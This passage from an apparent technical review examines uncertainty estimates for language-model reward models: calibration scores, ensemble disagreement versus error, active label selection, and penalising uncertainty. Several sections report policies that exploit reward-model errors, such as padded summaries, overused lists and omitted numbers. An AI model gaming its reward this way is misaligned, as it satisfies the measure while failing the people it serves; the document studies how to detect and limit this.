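Here a is the accuracy, and CT and CF are the shares of all pairs that are confident and right or confident and wrong. Suppose a model is right on 80% of pairs, and is confident on half of its correct predictions and a fifth of its errors. CT is then 0.40 and CF is 0.04, so the score is 0.37. The model's confident predictions are right 91% of the time, compared with 80% overall, so its confidence is informative. But if the same model gave every prediction zero uncertainty, all of them would count as confident and its score would rise to 0.40. A high ranking is therefore not clear evidence of good uncertainty estimates.

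The paper also puts limits on the preference probabilities. The upper limit combines the top of A's interval with the bottom of B's:

upper limit = σ(r_A + βu_A − r_B + βu_B)

The lower limit does the reverse. Adding the two separate uncertainties in this way gives the widest range they allow. For the responses at (1, 1) and (0, 1), with a margin of 1 and β = 0.5, the limits are 50% and 88%. Using the margin's own uncertainty instead would give limits of 72% and 74%.

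The limits count as calibrated if the observed rates stay within them. The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) sorts pairs into bins by their upper limit and measures how far the observed rates exceed it:

EBCE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × max(observed rate in b − average upper limit in b, 0)

When every pair is entered in both orders, the lower limits give the same EBCE as the upper limits. If a bin's average upper limit is 80% and people prefer the response 85% of the time, the bin's gap is five points, but if they prefer it only 60% of the time, the gap is zero. EBCE does not penalise limits that are too wide, so a method that always gave limits of 0% and 100% would have a perfect EBCE.

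The paper analyses two models most closely, Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. For both, all four methods gave an ECE below 0.1 and an EBCE below 0.01. Across all the models, EBCE was usually below 0.04, but it was much higher for the head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The ECEs here aren't directly comparable with the lower ones that Zeng and colleagues measured on held-out pairs, because RewardBench comes from a different source than the training data and its labels mark correct answers as well as preferences.

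The Bayesian linear head ranked highest in most settings but fell behind the head ensemble after training on UltraFeedback. Some of the differences between methods may come from how often each one was confident, which depends on β. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the Bayesian head and 2 for the head ensemble and dropout. They also left the factor p(1 − p) out of the Bayesian head's matrix to save computation, which makes its uncertainties smaller. In the example with 500 pairs, this omission lowers the uncertainty about accuracy from 0.10 to 0.04.

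The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian head and the head ensemble, which can't change the features, did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. They did worse than LoRA and dropout, which adjust the network itself, when they started from a general-purpose Qwen3 model. The Skywork models had already learned from hundreds of times more preference pairs than most of the training sets contained, so their advantage may reflect the amount of data as well as better features. The ranking improved less and less as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence.

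*RewardUQ* did not train any policies against these reward models. RewardBench's responses are fixed in advance, so the results don't show whether the intervals widen on the high-scoring responses that a policy learns to produce.

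## Does ensemble disagreement show where a reward model is wrong?

Ensemble disagreement only partly shows where a reward model is wrong. If the reward models in an ensemble disagree about a response, at least some of them have scored it wrongly. But they can all make the same mistake, and disagreement doesn't reveal those errors. Experiments since 2022 have found a modest link between disagreement and error, as well as several kinds of faults in responses that whole ensembles rewarded.

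### A labeller with known preference rates

Researchers can't compare disagreement with error on individual pairs when each pair has only one human choice. In 2022, Gleave and Irving avoided this problem by simulating a labeller. They trained a reward model on all of their summary comparisons and treated its probabilities as the true preference rates. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, drawing new labels at random from those probabilities. For example, a summary that the simulated labeller gave 70% had a 70% chance of being labelled the winner.

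For each pair, disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities, and error is the KL divergence between the predicted probabilities and the labeller's. The rank correlation between disagreement and error is 1 if both rank the pairs in the same order and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. It rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, the highest of any ensemble tested. Training the members on different random halves of the data made no significant difference.

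Gleave and Irving conclude that the uncertainty estimates were poor, since disagreement explained at most 13% of the variance in error. But even perfect estimates would not give a correlation of 1, because a model can be very uncertain about a pair and still happen to be right. If each error were a random draw from a normal distribution whose standard deviation the ensemble estimated exactly, the rank correlation would depend on how much those standard deviations varied. It would be about 0.45 if about two thirds of them lay within a factor of 1.65 of the median, and about 0.7 if the factor were 2.7. A correlation of 0.36 is therefore weak, but less so than it seems from the 13% figure.

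Gleave and Irving also suggest that ensembles of thousands of models might be good enough, but this seems doubtful. By the formula given earlier for the noise in an ensemble's spread, the variance estimate has a relative error of 100% with three members and 22% with 42. Much of the improvement from 0.25 to 0.36 may have come from reducing this noise, and larger ensembles would have little of it left to remove.

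### Does disagreement help developers choose what to label?

Human comparisons are expensive, so developers want to collect the most informative ones. Choosing training examples this way is called active learning, and it is a practical test of uncertainty estimates. If ensemble disagreement identifies the pairs a reward model would learn most from, labelling those pairs should improve the model faster than labelling random ones.

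In Gleave and Irving's experiment, ensemble disagreement did not show where the reward model was wrong. They used a model with 417 million parameters to choose 4,096 comparisons from the Reddit data, which already had human labels. At each step, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and picked one. One version picked the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 50%, and another picked the one with the highest variance between ensemble members. A third used Thompson sampling, which selects a random member and follows its scores. None of the three produced a model significantly more accurate than one trained on random comparisons.

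The 50% rule probably failed because it often picks pairs on which people are split, where one more label improves the model little. Choosing pairs by ensemble variance should avoid this problem, but it failed too. Gleave and Irving think this is because all the ensemble members started from the same pretrained language model and stayed too similar.

An older result was more positive. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used the same rule, choosing the clips of simulated robots and Atari games with the highest variance across an ensemble for people to compare. According to Gleave and Irving, this reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of the tasks. The original paper calls the rule a crude approximation and reports that it made performance worse in some tasks. Its reward models did not share a pretrained language model, which fits Gleave and Irving's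 explanation. The benefit can be small even in control tasks. In *LEMUR* (2026), choosing the most uncertain pairs gave a modest gain, and random choice achieved most of the possible performance.

### Avoiding redundant labels

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) used the same Reddit comparisons to test a different kind of ensemble, made of small networks on top of a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters. Choosing the pairs with the most epistemic uncertainty again did no better than random choice on Reddit summaries, although it did help on a separate test set of news summaries. Using base models with 70 and 140 billion parameters didn't change the Reddit result.

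Melo and colleagues attribute the failure to redundancy. Developers send pairs out for labeling in large batches, and a rule that scores each pair separately can fill a batch with pairs that test the same thing. In the paper's experiment, only about 70% of the prompts in each batch were distinct.

In the earlier example of accuracy and humour, the reward model has an uncertainty of 1.00 about humour, so all the pairs that differ in humour rank high for labelling. About 12 labels on pairs that differ by 1 in humour would halve the uncertainty to 0.50, but reducing it to 0.20 would take 96. In a batch of 100 such pairs, the first 12 labels would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than the other 88 combined.

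Their solution is to choose pairs by

uncertainty + β × novelty

where β is a weight. The novelty of a prompt is high if it lies far from other prompts in the language model's feature space, and it falls as the algorithm selects prompts nearby. The algorithm updates novelty after every choice, even within a batch. To reach the same log loss as random choice, this method needed 33% fewer labels on Reddit and 68% fewer on the news summaries.

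Redundancy is a less convincing explanation for Gleave and Irving's result. Their algorithm chose each pair from 16 random candidates, which makes it hard to collect many near-duplicates. Such a small pool also limits how much any selection rule can gain, since even the best candidate may not be very informative.

### Larger gains with new responses

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, gave their algorithm much more choice. For each prompt, a small Gemini model wrote 100 new responses, and the algorithm selected one of the 4,950 possible pairs for comparison. The ensemble had ten small networks on top of the frozen language model. A larger reward model, trained on human choices, simulated the annotators.

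The best method was double Thompson sampling. It picks a random member of the ensemble and takes the response that member scores highest, then repeats this until it gets a second, different response. It matched the performance of 30,000 randomly sampled pairs with about a tenth as many. Choosing the pair with the highest variance worked very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues think this is because it kept collecting information about responses that earlier labels had shown to be poor.

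Another possible reason is that double Thompson sampling can expose mistakes that all members share. If every member ranks the same bad response first, the first draw selects it, and so does every repeat of the second draw. After 30 attempts, the algorithm picks the second response at random. The annotator then compares the overrated response with an ordinary one and can reject it. A variance-based rule would tend to skip this pair because the members agree about it.

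Dwaracherla and colleagues also checked the ensemble's uncertainty by testing its joint predictions of several labels. Suppose two comparisons both depend on whether people like humour. If half the members give the funnier response a 90% chance of winning each comparison and the other half give it 10%, the ensemble's average is 50% for each, the same as a single model that predicts 50%. But the ensemble's probability that the funnier response wins both is ½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.1², or 41%, compared with 25% for the single model. If people consistently like or dislike humour, the ensemble's joint prediction is better. In the experiment, the ensemble and a single reward model had similar log loss on individual labels, but the ensemble did much better on joint predictions.

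*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) applied related ideas to reinforcement learning with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. With fewer than 20,000 labels, its algorithm matched a standard pipeline that used 200,000. Uncertainty estimates alone do not account for this tenfold reduction in labels, because the algorithm also updated the reward model and policy after every batch of 64 prompts and added a small constant to the training signal to keep the policy from collapsing.

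| Study | What the algorithm chose from | Labels | Result against random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | 16 existing pairs at a time | Human | No gain |
| Melo and colleagues, uncertainty only | Existing pairs, in batches | Human | No gain on Reddit, some on news |
| Melo and colleagues, with novelty | Existing pairs, in batches | Human | 33% and 68% fewer labels |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | 100 new responses per prompt | Simulated | About 90% fewer labels |

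The largest savings in labels come from experiments with simulated annotators, which choose according to a single score and the Bradley-Terry formula. Real preferences often don't follow that formula, so the savings with people may be smaller. The studies also measured success differently. Gleave and Irving tested predictions on held-out pairs, as did Melo and colleagues, while Dwaracherla and colleagues tested how good the best of 100 responses was. Picking the best response requires accurate scores only near the top, where double Thompson sampling concentrates its labels.

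### Twenty-five reward models per task

Disagreement is useful for choosing what to label if it reveals enough errors to save effort, even if it misses some. Training a policy is a harder test, because the policy can exploit the errors that remain. In work first posted in 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues tested this on three tasks: Reddit summaries, helpful dialogue, and news summaries that had to agree with the source article. For each task, they trained the set of reward models described earlier, with 25 of each size from five pretraining runs.

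At the largest size, the models' accuracy on held-out data averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, 69.2% on dialogue and 91.3% on factual consistency, with standard deviations of 0.8 points or less. Their differences appeared when the researchers used one model to pick the best of n responses and scored that response with the others. The table gives average scores for Reddit summaries.

| n | Score from the model that chose | Models with the same pretraining | Models with different pretraining |
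|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

At n = 64, the model that chose the summary scored it 0.53 higher than models with different pretraining, but only 0.25 higher than models with the same pretraining. About half of the visible overestimate therefore came from errors shared by models with the same pretraining. The values in the last column may also be too high, because all 25 models were trained on the same human comparisons.

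Disagreement also grew during reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining. The researchers measured it every 2,000 steps by sampling five summaries per prompt from the policy and comparing how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rising disagreement was therefore a sign that the policy was producing summaries that the reward models scored less reliably.

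### How much the ensembles helped

Eisenstein and colleagues then combined reward models into ensembles of five. For Reddit summaries, they used the average score of the largest models to choose the best of 64 responses. An even larger reward model, trained on the same comparisons, judged the chosen response against an ordinary one from the same policy. The chosen response won 90% of the time with an ensemble whose members had different pretraining, 87.3% with one whose members shared their pretraining, and 85.3% with a single reward model. For dialogue, with the best of 32, the figures were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%.

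The larger reward model may share errors with the ensembles, so these figures could overstate how well the ensembles did. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on the preference data, as a judge. Single reward models still did significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining did significantly better still on Reddit summaries, but not on dialogue.

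In reinforcement learning, ensembles delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it. The next table shows the larger reward model's scores for dialogue policies trained against the smallest reward models, at two strengths of the KL penalty. The ensembles average their members' scores.

| Reward used in training | Stronger penalty (0.1) | Weaker penalty (0.025) |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | −0.35 |
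| Ensemble, same pretraining | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Ensemble, different pretraining | 1.51 | 1.22 |

All three rewards worked about equally well with the stronger penalty. With the weaker penalty, quality collapsed for the single model and fell nearly as far for the ensemble with shared pretraining, but it fell much less for the more diverse ensemble. PaLM 2's evaluations showed more over-optimisation than the larger reward model's, which suggests that the larger reward model shared some of the errors.

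### Faults that every member rewarded

Even the most diverse ensembles failed to catch some patterns in the policies' outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues read the outputs of trained policies, looked for striking changes, and measured each change during training, both with the ensemble and with its individual members.

- In dialogue, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, whether people had preferred them or not. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were.
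- Reddit summaries doubled in length. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but the policy's were much longer than any typical summary in the data.
- The longest passage that a Reddit summary shared with its source also doubled.
- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries also left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors.

Policies trained on each ensemble member alone developed the same habits, so averaging the members could not cancel those habits out. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same way.

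Suppose three reward models have each learned from slightly unequal pairs that longer summaries are better. For each extra unit of length, they add 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 to the score.

| Extra length | Members' margins | Spread of margins | Members' probabilities | Spread of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 1, 1.4 | 0.33 | 65%, 73%, 80% | 6.4 points |
| 5 | 3, 5, 7 | 1.6 | 95%, 99%, 99.9% | 2.1 points |
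| 10 | 6, 10, 14 | 3.3 | 99.8%, 99.995%, 99.9999% | 0.1 points |

If people like slightly longer summaries but dislike very long ones, all three models become more wrong as length grows. They always agree that the longer summary is better and disagree only about how much better. The standard deviation of their probabilities falls almost to zero, because all three probabilities are close to 100%. The standard deviation of their margins does grow, but the average margin grows just as fast, and a longer summary always gets a higher score even after subtracting the standard deviation from the average.

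### Shared and unshared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a general account of what disagreement can and can't detect. Suppose the members' scores are on a common scale. For a given prompt, member j's score for a response is

score = quality + shared error + member j's own error

Each ensemble member's error is the sum of a shared error, which is the same for all members, and its own error, which is independent of the others'. If each member's total error has variance σ² and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, then the shared error has variance ρσ² and each member's own error has variance (1 − ρ)σ².

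Averaging the scores of J members divides only the unshared variance by J:

error variance of the mean = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / J

Disagreement is the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. The shared error cancels out of these distances, so

expected disagreement = (1 − ρ)σ² × (J − 1) / J

If five models each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the error variance of their mean is 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68, and their expected disagreement is 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. Averaging about 1.5 models (1/0.68) with independent errors would give the same error variance. Adding more models can't help much, because the error variance of the mean never falls below 0.6.

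| Correlation of errors | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

The members of the ensemble in the bottom row disagree least, but their average is the least reliable. Choosing the ensemble whose members agree more can therefore mean choosing the worse one.

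Within a single ensemble, disagreement may not identify the responses with the largest errors either. If the errors are normally distributed with the same variances for every response, the disagreement on a response is statistically independent of the error in the ensemble's average. Any link must then come from differences between responses. An unfamiliar response may tend to have both a large shared error and large individual errors, which would make high disagreement some sign of a large error. Gleave and Irving measured a weak positive correlation between disagreement and error, as we would expect if this happens to some extent.

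### Why scores alone can't reveal the shared part

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the members' scores can measure the shared error without further assumptions. Suppose all five members give a response a score of 2. Its quality could be 2, with no error, or −1, with a shared error of 3. The scores are identical in both cases, so nothing calculated from them can distinguish the two. The same holds for any number of responses, because lowering a response's quality and raising the shared error by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged.

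An outside measure of quality, which the paper calls an anchor, can help reveal errors that all the ensemble members share, but noise in the anchor can look like a shared error. Researchers estimate each member's error by subtracting the anchor from its score. If the anchor is 1 too high for some response, every member appears to be 1 too low. In a simulation, the true error variance of the ensemble mean was 0.625, but the estimate was 1.626 with an anchor whose noise had a variance of 1. With two anchors whose noise was independent, the covariance between the two sets of estimated errors was 0.623.

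Real anchors may not be independent or even sensible. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible anchors. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank responses in opposite orders.

### Tests on real reward models

The paper's simulations cover 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates. The results agree with the theory, but the simulations draw errors from the distributions the theory assumes, so they mainly check the mathematics and the code.

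In a more informative test, Afrin and Shihab took four real reward models from three model families and measured their errors against another reward model. The four were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models, close to the result in the worked example. This estimate may be too low, because noise in the single reference model makes the errors look more correlated than they are.

In another experiment, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 maths problems, and ensembles of up to five reward models chose among them. The researchers could check these answers exactly. On the 120 test problems, ensembles of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. They also overstated the quality of the chosen answer less. None of the five alternatives to a simple average, including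 one that subtracted a penalty for disagreement, was clearly better at picking correct answers. The differences were hard to detect because only about 3% of the answers were correct.

Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn the theory into a guarantee. Their certificate uses a sample of checked answers to set an upper limit on how far the chosen answer can fall short of the best one available. It adds a margin to the estimated error variance to allow for sampling noise. With 80 pairs of answers, the margin was about 0.61, while the typical estimated variance was 0.017. In all 855 combinations of models, aggregation rule and number of candidates, the certificate therefore guaranteed only that the shortfall was at most 1, which is always true when quality is measured from 0 to 1. Reducing the margin to the size of the variance would take about 100,000 pairs.

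The paper's last experiment used disagreement to choose training prompts for a policy. Across three training runs, prompts with high disagreement led to an average score 0.023 higher than random prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.023 to 0.069. With so few runs, the result is compatible with a useful gain, no gain or a loss.

### What disagreement and agreement license

High disagreement guarantees that the members are wrong on average, by at least a known amount. For any response, with all scores on the same scale as quality,

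average squared error of the members = squared error of their mean + disagreement

Suppose five members score a response 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3. The mean is 2 and the disagreement, measured as variance, is 0.8. If the true quality is 2, the mean is correct and the members' average squared error is 0.8. If the true quality is −1, the squared error of the mean is 9 and the members' average squared error is 9.8. Disagreement of 0.8 therefore gives a developer good reason not to rely on a single member, and often a reason to ask for a human label. It doesn't justify treating the response as bad, because the mean may be correct.

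A developer can conclude much less from low disagreement. If all five members score the response 2, they can expect a similar model trained in the same way to give it about 2 as well. The formula then shows only that the members and their mean are equally wrong, not how large the error is. The riskiest responses for training are those with high scores and low disagreement, because the policy will learn to produce them and the ensemble gives no warning if the scores are wrong.

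New human labels can test those responses. Suppose all the members of an ensemble give a trained policy's responses about a 90% chance of beating the starting model's, but people prefer them in only 70 of 100 pairs. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 79%, so 100 choices are enough to expose an error that comparing the members would miss. The developer should draw these pairs at random from the high-scoring responses, since choosing pairs on which the members disagree would leave out the errors they share. Annotators who don't check facts will still prefer responses that state mistakes confidently.

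Verifiable answers avoid that problem because an exact check of a maths solution or a program doesn't depend on anyone's impression. But such checks exist only for some tasks, and they measure correctness instead of preference. They also help only if the policy sometimes succeeds. When Afrin and Shihab tried a coding benchmark, none of the answers passed the tests, so they could not use the tests to distinguish better answers from worse ones.

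Measuring a response's distance from the training data requires no labels, and Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that explicitly account for this distance. It can be used to flag a response even when every ensemble member gives it the same score. Sometimes a simple count is enough, as when the share of responses written as lists rises from 8% to 50%. Melo and colleagues' novelty score is a more general measure for prompts, but it relies on the language model's own features and can be high for nonsensical prompts. A developer can use distance to choose which unanimous scores to check, but an unusual response may also be unusually good, so a person or an exact test is needed to find out whether its score is wrong.

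## Does penalising uncertainty prevent over-optimisation?

Penalising uncertainty only partly prevents over-optimisation. Penalising ensemble disagreement has reduced it in experiments where a large reward model took the place of human judges. On human preference data, averaging the ensemble's scores has worked about as well, and no such penalty catches errors that all the members share. These experiments are a practical test of the uncertainty estimates, because if disagreement marks the responses whose scores are too high, lowering those scores should produce better policies.

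### Rules for a cautious reward

Suppose an ensemble's members give a response the scores r₁ to r_K, with mean μ and variance s². The plain average uses μ as the reward. Developers who want more caution have three main options:

- **Worst member:** use the lowest score, min(r₁, …, r_K).
- **Penalty:** use μ − λs², or μ − λs, where λ sets the strength.
- **Filter:** discard any response whose variance exceeds a threshold, and use μ for the rest.

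The table applies these rules to three responses, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Worst member | Mean − 0.5 × variance | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 3, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| B | 2.2, 2.1, 2, 1.9, 1.8 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.99 | 2 |
| C | 4.2, 4.1, 4, 3.9, 3.8 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.99 | −1 |

A has a higher average score than B because two members badly overrate it. The penalty and the worst-member rule both pick B instead, and a filter with a threshold of 1 removes A. C is a confident wrong answer that every member overrates, so every rule picks it when it is among the candidates.

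A penalty can even steer the choice towards a shared error. If every member scored A two points higher, A would have the highest mean score, 5. The penalty would lower A's score to 3.4, leaving C with the highest score even though it is worse.

The strength of a variance penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so λ has to be halved to keep the same choices. The same λ therefore penalises uncertainty more heavily in a reward model with inflated margins. A penalty on the standard deviation avoids this problem.

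The worst-member rule has no λ, but enlarging the ensemble increases the penalty much as raising λ would. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 20 is 1.87 below. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the implicit rewards of several DPO policies, subtracts an average for each prompt to give them a common zero point, and then applies the rule.

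### Early results with synthetic labels

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested the average, the worst-member rule and the variance penalty. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold standard and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among annotators. Each ensemble had five smaller reward models, all trained from the same pretrained model on the same data. They differed only in the random initialisation of the final layer and the order of the data.

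The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. For reward models with 44 million parameters, using an ensemble instead of a single model raised the final gold score by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually declined when the ensemble members' scores were simply averaged, but not under either of the two cautious rules.

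In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, and the resulting policy had a much lower gold score.

The next table shows how often the gold model preferred responses obtained with an ensemble to those from a single reward model. All the reward models were trained on noisy labels, and the penalty used λ = 0.5.

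| Method and reward model size | Average | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, most of the gain came from averaging. In reinforcement learning, the penalty added another seven or eight points, although the results varied by three to four points depending on which single model the ensemble was compared with.

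Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement within the ensemble during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the ensemble's average reward, but only by about 20% when a penalty with λ = 0.1 was added. This confirms that the penalised policy learned to avoid responses on which the ensemble disagreed. It doesn't show that those responses were bad, because the penalty discourages them whether they are good or bad.

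### Why human data gave a more negative answer

The synthetic set-up leaves out some of the errors that matter most. The gold model defines quality, so if it overrates long answers, a smaller model that learns the same bias counts as correct. Random label flips don't give the ensemble a shared bias either, since they are as likely to favour the shorter answer as the longer one. People make more consistent mistakes, such as rewarding convincing details without checking them.

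Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human comparisons for two of their three tasks and found the shared faults described earlier, such as the overuse of lists. They also optimised their policies harder, training each one roughly to convergence at every KL weight. Coste and colleagues instead recorded the gold score and divergence as a run progressed, and a policy partway through a run may not yet have found the highest-scoring responses available at that divergence.

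Their comparison of rules also favoured the plain average. These win rates are for best-of-n with the largest reward models, in ensembles whose members had different pretraining:

| Rule | Reddit summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Average | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Worst member | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The cautious rules slightly outperformed the average only for smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. In reinforcement learning, the results were mixed. For dialogue policies trained against the smallest reward models with a weak KL penalty, subtracting the standard deviation raised the evaluation score from 0.04 to 0.24 when the ensemble members shared their pretraining, but lowered it from 1.22 to 0.64 when their pretraining differed. On Reddit summaries, subtracting the standard deviation slightly helped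 the more diverse ensemble at one KL weight and slightly hurt it at another.

### Deriving a pessimistic reward

Hahami and colleagues show that the average, the worst-member rule and the variance penalty are all versions of one formula. They replace a response's single score with a probability distribution p over the rewards it might deserve. An imaginary adversary may swap p for a less favourable distribution Q, but pays a cost of β times the KL divergence between them. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

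r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) }

To solve this, let Q* be the distribution obtained by multiplying the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. For any Q, the total then equals

β KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

Only the first term depends on Q, and its minimum is zero, at Q = Q*. The pessimistic reward is therefore

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

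When β is very large, the adversary can barely change p, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, it gives the worst member's score. If p is a normal distribution, the formula becomes μ − s²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

The normal assumption can fail badly when an ensemble's scores form two clusters. For example, if half the members score a response 4 and the other half score it 0, the mean is 2 and the variance is 4.

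| β | Exact formula | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | −2 |

At β = 0.5, the variance penalty gives a reward lower than any member's score.

Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the weight of the KL penalty on the policy, which gives developers a default value for λ. They note that the two weights play different roles and need not be equal. The default is also far from the values that have worked in practice. The KL weight of 0.01 used by Coste and colleagues would imply λ = 50, a hundred times the λ of 0.5 they used.

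The penalty comes from the decision to guard against the worst plausible case. Uncertainty alone does not justify it. In the same paper, a Bayesian calculation without an adversary gives μ + s²/(2β) for a normal distribution, so uncertain responses receive a bonus.

The formula also requires variances that match the real errors. If the error's standard deviation is 1 but the ensemble's estimate is 0.5, the penalty is a quarter of the correct size. In the earlier example of five reward models with correlated errors, disagreement was less than half the error variance of their mean, so the penalty would be less than half the correct size. A Bayesian head's distribution is normal by construction, so it doesn't need the normal approximation, but its variance still has to be right. The paper is purely theoretical and includes no tests on a reward model.

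An error in the estimated variance matters only if it differs between responses to the same prompt, because penalising them all equally has no effect. A useful estimate must therefore distinguish reliable scores from unreliable ones on the same prompt.

### Using intervals during training

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction intervals instead of an ensemble. Its reward model learns from numerical ratings and predicts several quantiles of the rating a response will get. With 11 quantiles, for example, each of the ten gaps between neighbouring quantiles should contain about 10% of the ratings. The middle quantile serves as the score.

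To build an interval, the researchers take rated responses held out from training. For each one, they find how many adjacent gaps it takes to cover the actual rating, always using the narrowest block of that many gaps. If nine gaps are enough for 90% of these responses, the interval for a new response is its narrowest block of nine. This technique, called conformal prediction, guarantees that about 90% of new ratings fall inside their intervals. The guarantee requires the new responses to come from the same source as the held-out ones, and responses from a policy in training do not.

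The intervals are then used in a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and trains on each one's advantage, which is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the paper's example, four responses to a request for a brief tip have a mean score of 9. A good short answer scores 8 and a padded one scores 20, so their advantages are −0.15 and +1.66. Training would discourage the good answer and strongly reinforce the padded one.

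Pan and colleagues convert each interval's width into a noise variance. They subtract the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores to estimate the signal variance, and then compute

advantage = [signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)] × (score − group mean) / √(signal variance)

The fraction in brackets has the same form as the one used to correct the winner's score in the best-of-n example. The noisier a score is, the more the formula shrinks it toward the mean.

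In the illustration, the group's variance is about 44. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 4 for each of the others. Subtracting the average noise variance of 28 leaves a signal variance of 16. The padded answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.38, a large improvement. But the good answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.20, because the formula still subtracts the ordinary group mean, which the padded answer has inflated.

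The conversion also overstates the noise. In a normal distribution, a 90% interval is about 3.3 standard deviations wide, but the method divides the width by 1.64. This makes the standard deviation twice as large as it should be and the variance four times as large. If the average noise variance exceeds the variance of the group's scores, the estimated signal is close to zero and the policy learns almost nothing from that prompt.

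To test the intervals, the researchers took the least uncertain half of each test set and measured how much of the variance in ratings the scores explained. The scores explained 54% on HelpSteer, 79% on UltraFeedback and 99% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best rival results were 53%, 77% and 96%, and an ordinary ensemble reached 40%, 63% and 88%. Each method chose its own half and made its own predictions, so the gains could reflect more accurate scores as well as better uncertainty estimates.

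Pan and colleagues claim that their method reduces reward hacking, but their results come from fixed test sets, and they leave a broader evaluation in reinforcement learning to future work. The intervals may also measure the wrong kind of uncertainty, because they describe how much ratings vary among responses like those in the data, and this variation is largely aleatoric. When raters disagree about a response, it gets a wide interval even if the reward model predicts that disagreement perfectly, but the method doesn't guarantee a wide interval for an unfamiliar response.

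### What caution can cost

An unfamiliar response may be unusually good. Suppose a response has a true quality of 5, and the ensemble scores it 8, 8, 5, 2 and 2. The mean is correct at 5, but the variance is 7.2, so a penalty with λ = 0.5 lowers the score to 1.4. Response B from the first table, with a quality of 2, would then rank higher.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider an earlier best-of-n method too conservative because it penalises every unusual response, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about it. That method keeps the selected responses, as a group, close to the policy's ordinary output. Their own method penalises each response separately. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on the policy's ordinary answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The network's prediction error tends to be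 larger on unusual answers, and the method subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward.

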